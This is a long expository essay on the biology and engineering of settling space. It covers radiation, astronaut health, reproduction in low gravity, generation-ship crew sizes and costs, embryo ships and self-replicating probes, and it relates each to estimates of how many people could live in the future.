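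Zeitlin, one of the scientists who worked on the radiation measurements, told Space Daily that even an aluminium hull a foot thick "wouldn't change the dose very much". Such a hull weighs about 0.8 tonnes per square metre, while every square metre of ground at sea level on Earth has about 10 tonnes of air above it. Matching that on Mars would take around seven metres of loose soil. Less shielding might be enough. The 1975 NASA summer study design for the Stanford torus, a rotating colony for 10,000 people, called for 4.5 tonnes of rock per square metre, which the designers thought would keep the dose to about 5 mSv a year.

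Settlers on Mars could bury their homes under soil, which is plentiful, or build in caves. Spending an hour a day on the surface would add about 10 mSv a year to their radiation dose. Radiation would force people to live mostly underground, which would be unpleasant and require a lot of digging, but it wouldn't make a settlement impossible.

### Adult health in orbit

Most evidence about how weak gravity affects the body comes from weightlessness, which researchers call microgravity. Without enough exercise, astronauts lose roughly 1% to 1.5% of the bone density in their hips and legs each month. Muscles waste too, especially those that hold the body upright. Crews on the International Space Station exercise about two hours a day to slow both losses.

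Fluid also shifts towards the head, which may be why many astronauts' eyes change shape and their optic nerves swell. In a survey of about 300 astronauts that Mader and colleagues published in 2011, 29% reported worse vision after short flights and 60% after long ones. Glasses can correct most of these changes, though some have lasted for years.

The kidneys have received less attention. Siew, Nestler and colleagues (2024), in *Cosmic kidney disease*, analysed samples from 66 astronauts who stayed on the station for up to 180 days. In flight the astronauts excreted more calcium and produced less urine, which both make kidney stones more likely. In the year after a flight, astronauts develop stones at two to seven times the rate estimated before flight, and the estimated risk during flight is double that. One Soviet crew was about to begin an emergency return to Earth because a cosmonaut had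 a kidney stone when the stone passed.

Siew and colleagues also found kidney damage in mice given a dose of simulated cosmic rays equivalent to that of a round trip to Mars. Accelerators usually deliver such doses much faster than space does, so the result may not apply exactly to a crew. The finding is still worrying because kidneys can lose much of their capacity before anyone notices symptoms.

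The NASA Twins Study, the most detailed examination of a single long flight, compared Scott Kelly, who spent 340 days on the International Space Station, with his identical twin Mark, who stayed on Earth. More than 90% of the genes whose activity changed in orbit returned to normal within six months of landing. Scott's speed and accuracy on cognitive tests fell after the flight and hadn't fully recovered six months later. Because only one twin flew, the study can't show how common these changes are.

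Healthy adults can live in orbit for months and usually recover well after returning to Earth. Settlers would not have Earth's gravity to help them recover, but they also wouldn't need bodies suited to it. Weaker bones matter less where everything weighs less, as long as they are strong enough to withstand work, accidents and childbirth.

### Sperm, eggs and fertilisation

Holden treats reproduction as a chain of stages and multiplies their probabilities of success to get the chance of a healthy baby. On Earth, roughly 30% of fertilised eggs lead to a live birth, and most losses happen before the woman knows she is pregnant. If space made each of ten stages 5% less likely to succeed, the overall chance would fall to 0.3 × 0.95^10, or about 18%. A population could tolerate that, since couples could try more often. Damage still present at birth would be a much more serious problem.

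Freeze-dried sperm survive storage in orbit well. Japanese researchers kept freeze-dried mouse sperm on the International Space Station for five years and ten months, then injected it into eggs on Earth and obtained 168 pups, as Dunham (2021) reported in *Pioneering space reproduction research yields healthy baby mice*. The sperm had received 170 times as much radiation as samples stored on the ground. Members of the team estimate in *Development of a new device for manipulating frozen mouse 2-cell embryos* (Wakayama, Soejima and colleagues 2022) that such sperm would keep for more than 200 years on the station. Sperm is therefore practical to transport, but experiments on dried cells provide little evidence about how a living body makes sperm in space.

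*Male mice, caged in the International Space Station for 35 days* (Matsumura, Noda and colleagues, 2019) reports on 12 live males, some kept weightless and some in a centrifuge that imitated Earth's gravity. After their return, the mice had normal sperm and fathered healthy offspring. *Human development and reproduction in space* describes a later 35-day experiment with slightly less reassuring results. Molecules in the sperm were altered and 24 genes in the offspring's livers showed changed activity, although the researchers reported no liver problems.

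Sperm may have more trouble swimming to the egg without gravity. Nicole McPherson's team at Adelaide University put human, mouse and pig sperm through a small maze inside a clinostat, a machine that keeps turning cells so that they have no constant "down". The number that got through the maze fell by 30% to 50%, according to National Geographic's *Can Humans Get Pregnant in Space?* (2026). Adding progesterone, a hormone released near the egg, helped the sperm find their way.

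Evidence about eggs is scarcer and more worrying. Women can't replace the eggs they lose, and *Long-term space missions' effects on the human organism* cites an expert's projection that a typical trip to Mars could destroy up to half of a woman's supply. *The effect of space travel on human reproductive health*, a systematic review, found no original data on astronauts' fertility or their age at menopause. Several astronauts have had healthy babies after returning to Earth.

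In *Detrimental Effects of Microgravity on Mouse Preimplantation Development In Vitro*, Wakayama, Kawahara and colleagues (2009) fertilised mouse eggs in a clinostat, which simulates microgravity, and obtained 75 healthy pups after transferring the embryos to females in normal gravity. Live births were less common than in controls, however. *A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems* gives rates of 35%, compared with 63% for controls, for embryos transferred at the two-cell stage, and 16%, compared with 37%, for those transferred later.

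*Reproduction and the Early Development of Vertebrates in Space* (Proshchina et al., 2021) describes the best-documented attempt to mate mammals in orbit, in which a Soviet satellite carried five female rats and two males for 18.5 days. Two females showed signs of early pregnancy after landing, but none gave birth. The control rats on the ground didn't become pregnant either, so spaceflight may not have been the cause. The flown rats later had normal litters with partners that had stayed on Earth.

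### Embryos, pregnancy and birth

Two experiments have grown mouse embryos in orbit to the blastocyst stage, when the embryo is a hollow ball of about a hundred cells and almost ready to implant in the womb. In *Development of mouse preimplantation embryos in space*, Lei and colleagues (2020) kept 3,400 two-cell embryos for 64 hours in an automated incubator on a Chinese satellite. Some became blastocysts, but fewer than on Earth, and their cells had many DNA breaks. Low doses of radiation on the ground produced much the same damage, so Lei's team attributed it to cosmic radiation. Ruden and Rappolee (2024) review the results in *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis*.

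*Effect of microgravity on mammalian embryo development* (Wakayama, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2023) included a better comparison. Astronauts on the station thawed 720 frozen embryos, then kept half weightless and half in a centrifuge at Earth gravity for four days. A third group of 360 stayed on Earth. The researchers recovered only 72 of the weightless embryos, of which 17 (24%) had become blastocysts. So had 19 of the 61 recovered from the centrifuge (31%) and 82 of the 134 recovered on Earth (61%).

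The two groups in space had similar results, so weightlessness was probably not the main reason they did worse than the group on Earth. Bacteria had contaminated the samples, and traces of toxic antifreeze may have remained after thawing. These embryos received about ten times as much radiation as the embryos on the satellite but showed no extra DNA damage, so cosmic radiation is a doubtful explanation for the earlier damage.

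One finding does suggest that weightlessness has an effect. In 3 of 12 weightless blastocysts (25%), the cells that become the fetus appeared in more than one place instead of forming the usual single cluster, compared with about 7% on Earth. A split cluster can produce identical twins who share a placenta, which makes the pregnancy riskier. Three embryos are too few to establish an effect, and the astronauts had chemically preserved all 12 for study, so none could develop further.

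The evidence on pregnancy comes mainly from rats flown on two space shuttle missions of 11 and 9 days. They launched about halfway through pregnancy and landed on day 20, roughly two days before giving birth. Ruden and Rappolee report that the rats had twice as many of one kind of labour contraction as controls, but that length of labour, litter size, pup weight and maternal care were similar. This is quite encouraging for the second half of pregnancy, but the embryos had implanted before launch, and the births took place in normal gravity.

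No mammal has been shown to complete implantation, give birth, or grow from conception to adulthood in orbit. Holden thinks that a healthy live birth during an interplanetary flight would be possible but less likely than on Earth, and that cosmic rays would raise the risks of failed implantation and premature labour. Because a baby's brain develops over years, neurological or behavioural problems might appear long after an apparently successful birth.

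### Effects on later generations

In the most troubling recent result, spaceflight appeared to harm the fertility of mice conceived after their mothers returned to Earth. NASA kept female mice on the space station for 42 days and bred them five days after landing. The mothers' fertility fell only slightly, but their daughters had smaller egg reserves, lost their fertility early and produced fewer pups over nine months. The next generation also had smaller egg reserves. Lane Christenson, who led the research, told Live Science that "just about every marker we looked at had some differences" (*Spaceflight may harm the reproductive system of astronauts' kids and grandkids*).

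In *New research on ISS shows weightlessness causes significant harm to mice babies*, Zimmerman wrongly describes the pups as conceived and born in orbit. They were conceived on Earth, so the experiment didn't test pregnancy in space. The results suggest that the flight changed the mothers' eggs or bodies in ways that affected their descendants. Because the control mice stayed on the ground, the experiment also can't separate the effects of weightlessness from those of radiation, launch and landing.

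Results from shorter flights have been less alarming. Universe Today's *Space Mice Come Home and Start Families* reports that a Chinese mouse gave birth to nine pups less than a month after landing, and that six survived, a normal rate. But this was one mother, and the NASA mothers also seemed nearly normal at first. The harm became clear only when researchers followed their offspring into adulthood.

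If an effect like this occurred in people and worsened with each generation, it could prevent a permanent population, but if it stayed the same, fertility treatment might be enough. Two generations of mice, both raised on Earth, are too little evidence to tell.

### Gravity on Mars and the Moon

Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, and on the Moon it is 17%. Results from weightlessness can't be scaled to these levels, because some effects may vanish above a small threshold while others may persist unless gravity is nearly as strong as Earth's. Even weak gravity makes warm fluid rise, heavy cells sink and blood drain towards the feet, so a stage of reproduction that failed in weightlessness might still work on Mars. Success in weightlessness would be better evidence that the stage works on Mars than failure would be that it doesn't, since Martian gravity is closer to what mammals are used to.

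The best data on partial gravity are about muscle. For *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*, Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues (2026) kept 24 male mice on the station at four levels of gravity for about four weeks. The table combines their results with those of an earlier test at lunar gravity. It covers the soleus, a calf muscle especially sensitive to weightlessness, and the strength of the mice's front paws.

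| Gravity (Earth = 1) | Size of soleus fibres | Type of soleus fibres | Front-paw grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | shrank | changed from slow to fast | weaker |
| 0.16 | wasting prevented | changed from slow to fast | no result given |
| 0.33 | mostly preserved | partly changed | weaker |
| 0.67 | mostly preserved | preserved | preserved |
| 1 | preserved | preserved | preserved |

Mars's gravity falls between 0.33 g and 0.67 g, closer to the lower level, at which the mice lost strength. Each group had only five or six mice after losses. The mice did no special exercise, so human settlers might do better. Muscle size and muscle strength have different gravity thresholds, and bones, eyes, embryos and growing children may each have their own.

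Nobody has bred mammals at Martian or lunar gravity. An experiment with mice could do it in months, because they gestate for about three weeks and mature in another six to eight. The centrifuge that Tsuji's team used already produces the right gravity, but breeding would need larger housing and much longer stays. Wakayama and colleagues note that moving the animals to a different breeding room alters the females' cycles, which may prevent mating. Human pregnancy raises a harder ethical problem, because a child can't consent to take part.

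### Rotating habitats, drugs and genetic changes

If people do need Earth's gravity, rotation can imitate it. The floor of a spinning wheel pushes the people standing on it towards the centre, and they feel this push as weight. The acceleration it gives them is the radius times the square of the spin rate in radians per second. At two turns a minute, or 0.2094 radians per second, matching Earth's 9.81 metres per second squared takes a radius of 9.81 ÷ 0.2094², or about 224 metres. At four turns a minute, 56 metres would be enough, but people tend to feel sick when they turn their heads in a fast-spinning room.

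A wheel 450 metres across is large but needs no new physics, and two modules joined by a long cable would work the same way. No one has built a rotating habitat for people. The mouse centrifuge is good evidence that rotation can substitute for gravity, since spinning the mice to simulate Earth's gravity completely prevented the muscle changes that Tsuji's team had seen in weightless mice.

On Mars too, a rotating habitat could give people their Earth weight. It would move around a circular track, with its floor banked to combine Martian gravity with a sideways push of 9.1 metres per second squared. At two turns a minute, the track's radius would be about 207 metres. Pregnant women could live there for nine months, but if children also had to stay until they were grown, most of the city would have to rotate, and building the city in space would be simpler.

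Drugs can help with some problems. In a trial that LeBlanc and colleagues published in 2013, seven astronauts who exercised and took alendronate, an osteoporosis drug, largely avoided the usual bone loss. But doctors generally avoid giving such drugs during pregnancy, so they suit crews better than settlers who want children. No known drug makes it safe to live unshielded in deep space.

Genetic changes are further off. Tsuji and colleagues describe mice that lacked three related muscle genes and whose soleus fibres kept their normal type when researchers took the weight off their hind legs. Removing a different gene, involved in breaking down muscle, didn't fully prevent wasting in orbit. Hashimoto and colleagues reported in 2016 that a gene from tardigrades, tiny animals that tolerate extreme conditions, cut X-ray damage to DNA in cultured human cells by about 40%, far less protection than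 a few metres of soil gives. Changing embryos in this way would also create risks, and parents would have to wait decades to learn whether it had harmed their children.

### Which findings could rule out settlement

None of these findings rules out settling Mars. Radiation makes settlement more expensive, because homes need several tonnes of shielding per square metre. Bone loss, muscle loss and kidney stones add medical costs, but may be milder in Martian gravity than in orbit. The one plausible biological barrier is that people might be unable to have healthy children, generation after generation, at 38% of Earth's gravity. The mouse results make that a real possibility, but no experiment has tested it. The Moon is a worse prospect because its gravity is less than half as strong as that of Mars.

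If people could not have healthy children on Mars, that would also weaken Bostrom's biological estimate of 10^35 lives, which depends on how many planets people can live on. If children need something close to Earth's gravity, fewer planets qualify. Newberry's Solar System estimate would still hold, because it assumes most people live in space habitats, which can rotate to simulate gravity.

Those habitats face a different limit, the mass of their shielding. The Stanford torus needed 9.9 million tonnes of it for 10,000 people, or about 1,000 tonnes per person. At that rate, Newberry's 2 × 10^19 people would need more than three times the mass of the Earth. The main asteroid belt contains about 2.4 × 10^18 tonnes, enough to shield 2.4 × 10^15 people. That limit would cut the total for biological settlement of the Solar System from 10^27 lives to about 10^23.

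This is a rough figure. More crowded habitats would need less shielding per person, and a civilisation that could take planets apart would have far more rock. But if settlers had only the asteroids and built habitats like the torus, even certain success in settling the Solar System would produce fewer than the 10^24 lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. In their table, a one in a thousand chance of that success is enough to reach that number.

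## A crewed ship to another star

The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away, or about 40 trillion kilometres. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would take roughly 74,000 years to cover that distance. A ship would take 422 years at 1% of the speed of light and 42 years at 10%. If living people cannot make the crossing, biological settlement stops at the Solar System, however well cities on Mars or rotating habitats turn out.

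### Energy and fuel

A ship's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 100,000-tonne ship (10^8 kilograms) travelling at 0.1c (3 × 10^7 metres a second) has ½ × 10^8 × (3 × 10^7)^2 = 4.5 × 10^22 joules, as much energy as the world now uses in about 75 years. At 0.01c, the ship needs a hundredth of the energy but takes ten times as long to arrive.

A rocket must also carry its fuel, including the fuel it will use to stop. The rocket equation gives the cost:

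starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(total change of speed ÷ exhaust speed), where e is about 2.718.

The ratio of starting mass to final mass grows exponentially with the total change in speed because the ship must also accelerate the fuel it will burn later. Baxter, Benford and Miller (2015), in a review of the science in Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, give an exhaust speed of about 0.033c for Project Daedalus, a 1970s British design for an uncrewed fusion-powered probe. Suppose a crewed ship's engine manages 0.03c. Reaching 0.1c and then stopping requires a total change of 0.2c, so the ratio is e^(0.2/0.03), or about 786. A ship that arrives weighing 100,000 tonnes would need to start with 78.5 million tonnes of fuel.

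The table repeats the calculation for three speeds. The results are rough, not figures from a published design, and the travel times leave out the time spent speeding up and slowing down.

| Cruising speed | Time to Proxima Centauri | Kinetic energy of 100,000 tonnes | Same energy as world use over | Starting mass ÷ final mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | 74,000 years | 1.4 × 10^16 J | 13 minutes | 1.004 |
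| 0.01c | 422 years | 4.5 × 10^20 J | 9 months | 1.95 |
| 0.1c | 42 years | 4.5 × 10^22 J | 75 years | 786 |

At 0.1c, most of the energy goes into the exhaust, and the engine would have to release at least 3 × 10^24 joules, or more than 5,000 years of world energy use. At 0.01c, the ship needs only about its own weight in fuel, which is why designers of large crewed ships usually choose speeds near that. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compares designs that would cruise at 0.005c to 0.01c.

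A fast ship could carry less fuel if it didn't need its own engine to launch. In the novel *Aurora*, lasers in the Solar System provide most of the ship's acceleration to 0.1c, and it burns fuel only to brake. With exhaust at 0.03c, that would cut the mass ratio from 786 to 28. But Baxter and colleagues estimate that the ship would weigh 74 million tonnes, and that the lasers would need about 100,000 terawatts for 60 years, some 5,000 times the power humanity uses now. Braking would take 22.5 million tonnes of helium-3, a rare form of helium, and the Moon holds only about a million tonnes of it. The builders would have to extract it from a giant planet such as Jupiter, or use a fusion engine that runs on something else.

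A mass of 100,000 tonnes is small for a ship full of people. At the Stanford torus's 1,000 tonnes of shielding per person, that mass could protect only a hundred people. Hein and colleagues describe a ship made of stacked toruses that would carry 100,000 people and weigh ten million tonnes without fuel. Crowding people closer together, or storing the braking fuel around the habitat as a shield, would reduce the mass, though the engine would burn up the fuel shield as the ship slowed down.

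### The smallest healthy crew

Designers call a ship that would take centuries to reach another star a generation ship, because the original crew's descendants would complete the voyage. In a small, closed population, relatives may have children together, which makes inherited disease more likely. Chance events, such as an epidemic or too few girls being born in one generation, may also leave too few parents. Estimates of the smallest safe crew range from about 100 people to more than 40,000.

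The anthropologist John Moore made one of the low estimates of crew size, using a program he had written to study how small bands of hunter-gatherers survive and spread. The program gives each person a chance of dying, finding a partner and having children, and repeats this for each generation. Marin's *HERITAGE* (2017) reports that Moore arrived at a crew of 150 to 180 for a 200-year voyage, though Hein and colleagues give his range as 80 to 150. Moore wanted young, childless couples who would have their children late, which slows the turnover of generations. He also expected the travellers' descendants to come back to Earth, where they could marry into a large population, so he didn't ask whether they could found a new one.

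Cameron Smith, also an anthropologist, addressed that question and got a figure about a hundred times larger. *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith 2014) uses population genetics, including the effects of new mutations and genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in small groups. Smith assumed a 150-year voyage with at least one severe catastrophe, and wanted about 10,000 people to arrive. He calculated that 14,000 to 44,000 would need to depart, with 40,000 as the safe choice. His simulations suggested that about 2,000 people could last for centuries if numbers alone mattered, but he considered that too risky for a ship that nobody could rescue.

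Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, looked for the smallest starting crew that could complete the voyage. They simulated a 6,300-year trip to Proxima Centauri at 200 kilometres a second, about the top speed planned for NASA's Parker Solar Probe. Their ship holds 500 people, and each year the program calculates who dies and who may have a child. Women may have three children on average while the ship is below 90% of capacity, and new pregnancies stop above that level. Related couples may not have children, and a disaster kills 30% of the crew in year 2500. About half the voyages succeeded with 25 couples at the start, and all 100 simulated voyages succeeded with 98 people.

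The rules about births mattered more than the size of the crew. When Marin and Beluffi limited women to an average of two children, too few to replace the dead, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years.

Their figure of 98 is a lower limit, as they point out, because the program leaves out mutation and drift. A hundred successes in a hundred runs is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The disaster strikes long after the population has filled the ship, when it can most easily recover.

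Moore, Smith and Marin therefore disagree less about genetics than about the crew's purpose, how much bad luck to expect and how far the ship's rulers can control who has children with whom. Smith and Marin, working with Hein and other co-authors, settled on an intermediate design in which each ship has several modules of about 1,000 people, similar in size to many early farming villages. People could visit other modules and marry someone from them, and an epidemic in one module would not necessarily spread to the others.

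Frozen sperm and embryos from thousands of donors would add genetic variety with almost no added weight, so inbreeding is probably solvable. But they wouldn't help a crew that had lost too many of its adults.

### Upkeep and cost

A crew may need more people to maintain its skills than to stay genetically healthy. A ship between stars can't import spare parts, so it needs the same industrial supply chain as an independent Mars city, but without a planet to mine. Hein and colleagues say nobody knows how many people it takes to preserve all the necessary knowledge over many generations.

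Hein and colleagues also report a reliability model in which a large ship has a 99.99% chance of working throughout the trip only if three parts are replaced every second. Accepting an 85% chance lowers the rate to one part every 20 seconds. At three a second, a 422-year voyage would require about 40 billion replacements. No crew could do this by hand, so they conclude that the ship would need an advanced AI to maintain it.

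Hein and colleagues estimate that a generation ship would cost about $10^16, close to a century of the world's present economic output. At ordinary growth rates, they expect that no society could afford one before about 2300. AI could bring that date forward by speeding up growth, but it would also speed up the development of cheaper alternatives, which they think might make generation ships obsolete before anyone builds one.

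### Project Hyperion

The most recent large attempt to design a generation ship was a competition. The Initiative for Interstellar Studies (i4is), a British non-profit, launched it in November 2024 with a prize fund of $10,000, as Universe Today reported. Entrants had to design a ship for a 250-year journey to a habitable planet, according to i4is' *Project Hyperion* (2025). The organisers announced three winners from hundreds of entries in July 2025. Davies (2025), in *Project Hyperion Competition Results*, says the judges assessed how coherently and in how much detail each team had combined architecture, engineering and social science.

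First prize went to Chrysalis, which Walters describes in *Discover* magazine as a cylinder 36 miles (58 kilometres) long that could carry up to 2,400 people. According to element14, its designers assume a fusion engine called a Direct Fusion Drive and a journey of about 400 years to Proxima b, a planet of Proxima Centauri. That requires an average speed of just over 0.01c. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) points out that there is no practical way to propel anything so large, and that the designers might as well have said 4,000 years, or 40,000. The competition produced careful thinking about how people might live on such a ship, but it is not good evidence that anyone could launch one.

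### Robinson's objections and the replies

*Aurora* is about a generation ship that reaches the star Tau Ceti, 12 light years away, and fails there. Robinson sets out the argument behind it in the *Scientific American* essay *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?*. A ship has to be large enough for a stable ecosystem and small enough to accelerate and stop, and Robinson suspects that no size meets both conditions.

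The rocket equation doesn't support that suspicion. The mass ratio depends on speed, not size, so a ship twice as heavy needs twice the fuel. Cost limits the ship's size, but a rich enough society could choose a large, slow ship. Its ecosystem would have to last longer than a faster ship's.

Robinson's case is much better on ecosystems. Human bodies depend on many kinds of microbes, which may change in unexpected ways in a small, sealed world. Baxter and colleagues, who reject much of the novel's science, concede that nobody knows how to keep a closed ecology going for long. Biosphere 2 needed extra oxygen in under two years. They think this problem may prove harder than propulsion. Some readers of their review replied that machines should supply the air and water, with plants and animals kept mainly for the destination. That would avoid some ecological surprises but add to the billions of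 parts that wear out.

Robinson also expects life on board to require something close to a totalitarian state, because the ship would need to control births and assign essential jobs. In Marin and Beluffi's simulation, for example, couples may have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and only in years when the ship has room. Hein and colleagues are less worried, and expect the travellers to develop their own customs about family size, as societies on Earth have done.

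A crewed voyage also raises a problem of consent, because the first travellers would be volunteers whose children never chose the trip and could never leave. Benford (2015), a physicist and novelist, answers that emigrants have seldom asked their descendants' opinion, and that interstellar travel is no different in principle. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most emigrants' children had a whole country to move around in and some could go back, while a generation born in the middle of a 422-year voyage would live and die on the ship. Whether that is wrong probably depends on how good life aboard would be, and Benford notes that Robinson makes it seem quite pleasant until the colony fails.

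Robinson thinks the travellers would also face a problem on arrival, because any world they reach will be either alive, and perhaps dangerous, or dead, in which case making it habitable would take centuries. Baxter and colleagues find the deadly organism in Robinson's novel biologically implausible and see no reason why a slow transformation should matter in a galaxy billions of years old, but the travellers' ship would have to keep working in the meantime. A commenter on Benford's essay gave a better answer, which is that people who have lived in a space habitat for generations could stay in it and build more from local asteroids.

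Robinson argues that a voyage would be extremely difficult and would very probably fail, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. One of his conditions for trying is long practice in an ark orbiting the Sun, where the crew could get help. Hein and colleagues also want to test the technology in the Solar System for as long as a real voyage would last. Both sides therefore accept a timetable of centuries. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether a closed society can last that long.

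### Frozen embryos and machine parents

Another option is to send frozen embryos on a ship with no crew, as Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012) proposed in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*. Edwards (2021) reviews the idea in more detail in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*. At the destination, artificial wombs would gestate the embryos and androids would raise the children.

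Nobody would spend a lifetime in transit on such a ship, so it would need no food, air, artificial gravity or living space for the trip. A few storage tanks would hold 40,000 embryos, so even Smith's safest figure would be easy to meet. If leaving out the crew cut the ship to 1,000 tonnes, its kinetic energy at 0.1c would be about the same as that of a 100,000-tonne ship at 0.01c. If it used the same engine to speed up and stop, its mass at launch would still have to be 786 times its final mass.

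Frozen cells can't repair themselves, so damage from cosmic rays would build up throughout the trip. Shielding would help, and a small store needs little of it. A rock shield as thick as the Stanford torus's would weigh about 200 tonnes around a tank two metres across. Doctors already have some experience with long storage, and Edwards cites a birth from an embryo that had been frozen for 24 years. A ship could instead carry genomes as computer files, which are easy to copy and correct. Machines would then have to build human DNA and a living egg cell from the files, which nobody can currently do.

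Artificial wombs are a long way from what the plan requires. In 2017, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in a fluid-filled bag (Vence, *Artificial Womb Supports Premature Fetal Lamb Development*). The lambs were about as developed as a human fetus at 23 weeks. By September 2023, the team had tested the system on more than 300 lambs (Inverse, *Artificial Wombs Might Finally Reach Human Trials*). A 2023 briefing paper from the US Food and Drug Administration discusses such devices only as a treatment for extremely premature babies. In early 2026, the Philadelphia system was still moving towards its first human trial (iMedic, *Artificial Womb Technology Shows Promise for Extreme Preemies*).

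These devices take over a pregnancy that is more than half finished. The lamb arrives with its organs formed and an umbilical cord through which a machine can add oxygen to its blood. A frozen embryo has neither, and must first implant and grow a placenta. Researchers have kept human embryos alive in the laboratory for about two weeks after fertilisation, which leaves a gap of more than four months that no existing machine can cover. Nothing in physics prevents an artificial womb from covering it, and there are medical reasons to try, so a working device in the next century or two seems quite likely.

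Raising the children may be harder. An early Centauri Dreams discussion of embryo missions treats storage for several centuries as workable and child-rearing as the difficult part. Current AI systems can converse and teach, but no robot can safely feed, wash and comfort a baby for years without an adult to step in. Testing the method on Earth would mean raising children without human parents and waiting some twenty years to see how they turned out, which would be hard to justify.

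The children would also need somewhere to live. Proxima b is a doubtful choice, because its star's flares may make the surface uninhabitable, and Marin and Beluffi note that it may have lost its water long ago. The machines would probably have to build a shielded, rotating habitat and grow food in it before they thawed the first embryo. Hein and colleagues rank the embryo ship ahead of the generation ship on mass, trip time, cost, energy and safety. They rank it last of five options on passing on knowledge, because no adult would be there to teach. They also rank its technology as the most mature of the five, which seems much too generous. Their list also includes a ship of hibernating adults, but by 2020 nobody had kept a person in suspended animation for even an hour.

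Embryo missions thus avoid most of the biological problems of the voyage but require more capable machines. Machines that could mine, build and raise children around another star could also settle it without people, so humans would live there only if whoever controlled the machines wanted them there.

### The row of the table that depends on this trip

If generation ships, hibernation and embryo missions all fail, the estimate of 10^36 biological lives in the Milky Way in Newberry's table falls to zero. Bostrom's biological totals of 10^23 and 10^35 fall almost as far, because they also count people around other stars. Newberry's estimates for the Solar System and for digital lives in the Milky Way would remain.

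Slow ships would barely lower the row's estimate. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so ships at 0.01c could cross it in ten million years. Even if stops to build new ships made the spread a hundred times slower, it would take a billion years, or 0.01% of the 10^13 years that Newberry allows. The shielding limit that reduced the biological Solar System estimate doesn't reduce this one either. This estimate requires about 10^14 people per star, and the main asteroid belt alone could shield 2.4 × 10^15.

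The row's probability depends on whether living people can make the trip at all. There is too little evidence to rule this out, or to put the probability below the one in 10^12 that would be enough for Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

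## A self-replicating probe

A self-replicating probe would travel to another star, mine local rock, build a factory and send copies of itself onward. It would carry no people, so weak gravity, childbirth and inbreeding would not be obstacles. A factory that could build probes could probably also build computers for digital minds. Newberry's largest totals, 10^30 digital lives in the Solar System and 10^45 in the Milky Way, practically require self-replicating machines, because nobody could launch enough equipment from Earth.

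### Machines that build copies of themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replication in the 1940s and 1950s. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982) explains his scheme with a machine that floats in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine reads instructions from a tape, picks up parts until it finds each one it needs, and joins them as instructed. This produces a second machine with a blank tape. The first machine then copies its own tape onto the blank one without interpreting it, so the tape never has to describe itself. The last instruction switches the new machine on.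 Living cells similarly both read their DNA and copy it.

Von Neumann also proved, for a simplified world of squares on a grid, that a machine can copy itself in this way, so self-replication involves no logical contradiction. But the floating machine is supplied with finished parts, while a probe would find only rock, ice and gas. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) reports that the self-replicating hardware built so far also relies on ready-made parts.

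### Designs from 1980 to 2020

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) credits Michael Arbib with first proposing, in 1974, that self-replicating machines could explore the stars. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) gives the first engineering sketch. It enlarges Project Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered starship, into a probe that weighs 10.7 million tonnes with its fuel and cruises at 0.12c. The probe would take about 50 years to reach Barnard's star, six light years away, where it would land a 443-tonne "seed" on a small moon of a giant planet.

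The seed takes 500 years to grow into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, and the factory takes another 500 to build one new probe. If the seed started building the probe immediately, without growing first, it would take 390,000 years. These figures are rough, because Freitas derived them from Daedalus, statistics on American industry and an assumed tenfold improvement in technology.

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group designed a similar factory for the Moon. Its seed would weigh 100 tons and make its own weight in new machinery every year. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), one seed would become 512 by the tenth year if it took a year to set up and the number then doubled every year. If all the machines worked together on each new unit, the factory could produce about a million tons a year by the tenth year. After 18 years it could produce four billion tons a year, roughly the output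 of all human industry at the time.

Borgue and Hein designed a much smaller probe, weighing 70 kilograms, that copies only about 70% of its own mass. A robotic arm scoops up asteroid material, one module processes it into a printable metal clay, and a five-kilogram printer shapes the clay into parts. The chips, solar cells, lasers and wiring for every copy come from Earth. Ignoring development costs, launching one such probe becomes cheaper than launching a fleet of ordinary ones after about 17 copies. In 2020, they thought engineers could build it within ten years. It could not leave the Solar System because it runs on sunlight, and a reactor would be hard to fuel because asteroids contain so little uranium and thorium.

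### Closure and computer chips

Closure is the share of its own parts that a factory can make. Freitas and Zachary also apply the term to the energy and information a factory needs to run. They report estimates of 90% to 96% materials closure for some proposed space factories. The rest would be "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

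A factory with 96% closure can copy itself only until its supply of vitamin parts runs out. If it weighs 100 tonnes, each copy needs four tonnes of these parts, so a 100-tonne stock is enough for 25 copies. Ships from Earth could resupply a factory on the Moon, but not one at another star. Even a stock large enough for 1,000 copies would last only about ten doublings. *Are self replicating machines feasible* therefore treats closure of nearly 100% as the most critical requirement, counting the tools that make the parts as well as the parts themselves.

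Engineers can raise closure by adding machines to the factory, but those machines have parts that must also be made. According to Freitas and Zachary, this process never ends if making each part requires, on average, one or more new parts. If the average is 0.5, a factory that starts with 1,000 parts ends up with 2,000. If the average is 0.9, it ends up with 10,000. Nobody knows the average for a real factory built from raw rock.

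Some of the gaps exist because raw materials are scarce. *Lunar Demandite (2022)* reports that the Moon is short of copper, sodium and halogens, the group of elements that includes fluorine and chlorine. The 1980 lunar factory refines its ore with hydrofluoric acid, so it would have to recycle almost all of its fluorine. Freitas's factory digs up 3,860 kilograms of ore a second, about two-thirds of it to obtain molybdenum. Designers could solve that problem by choosing more common metals.

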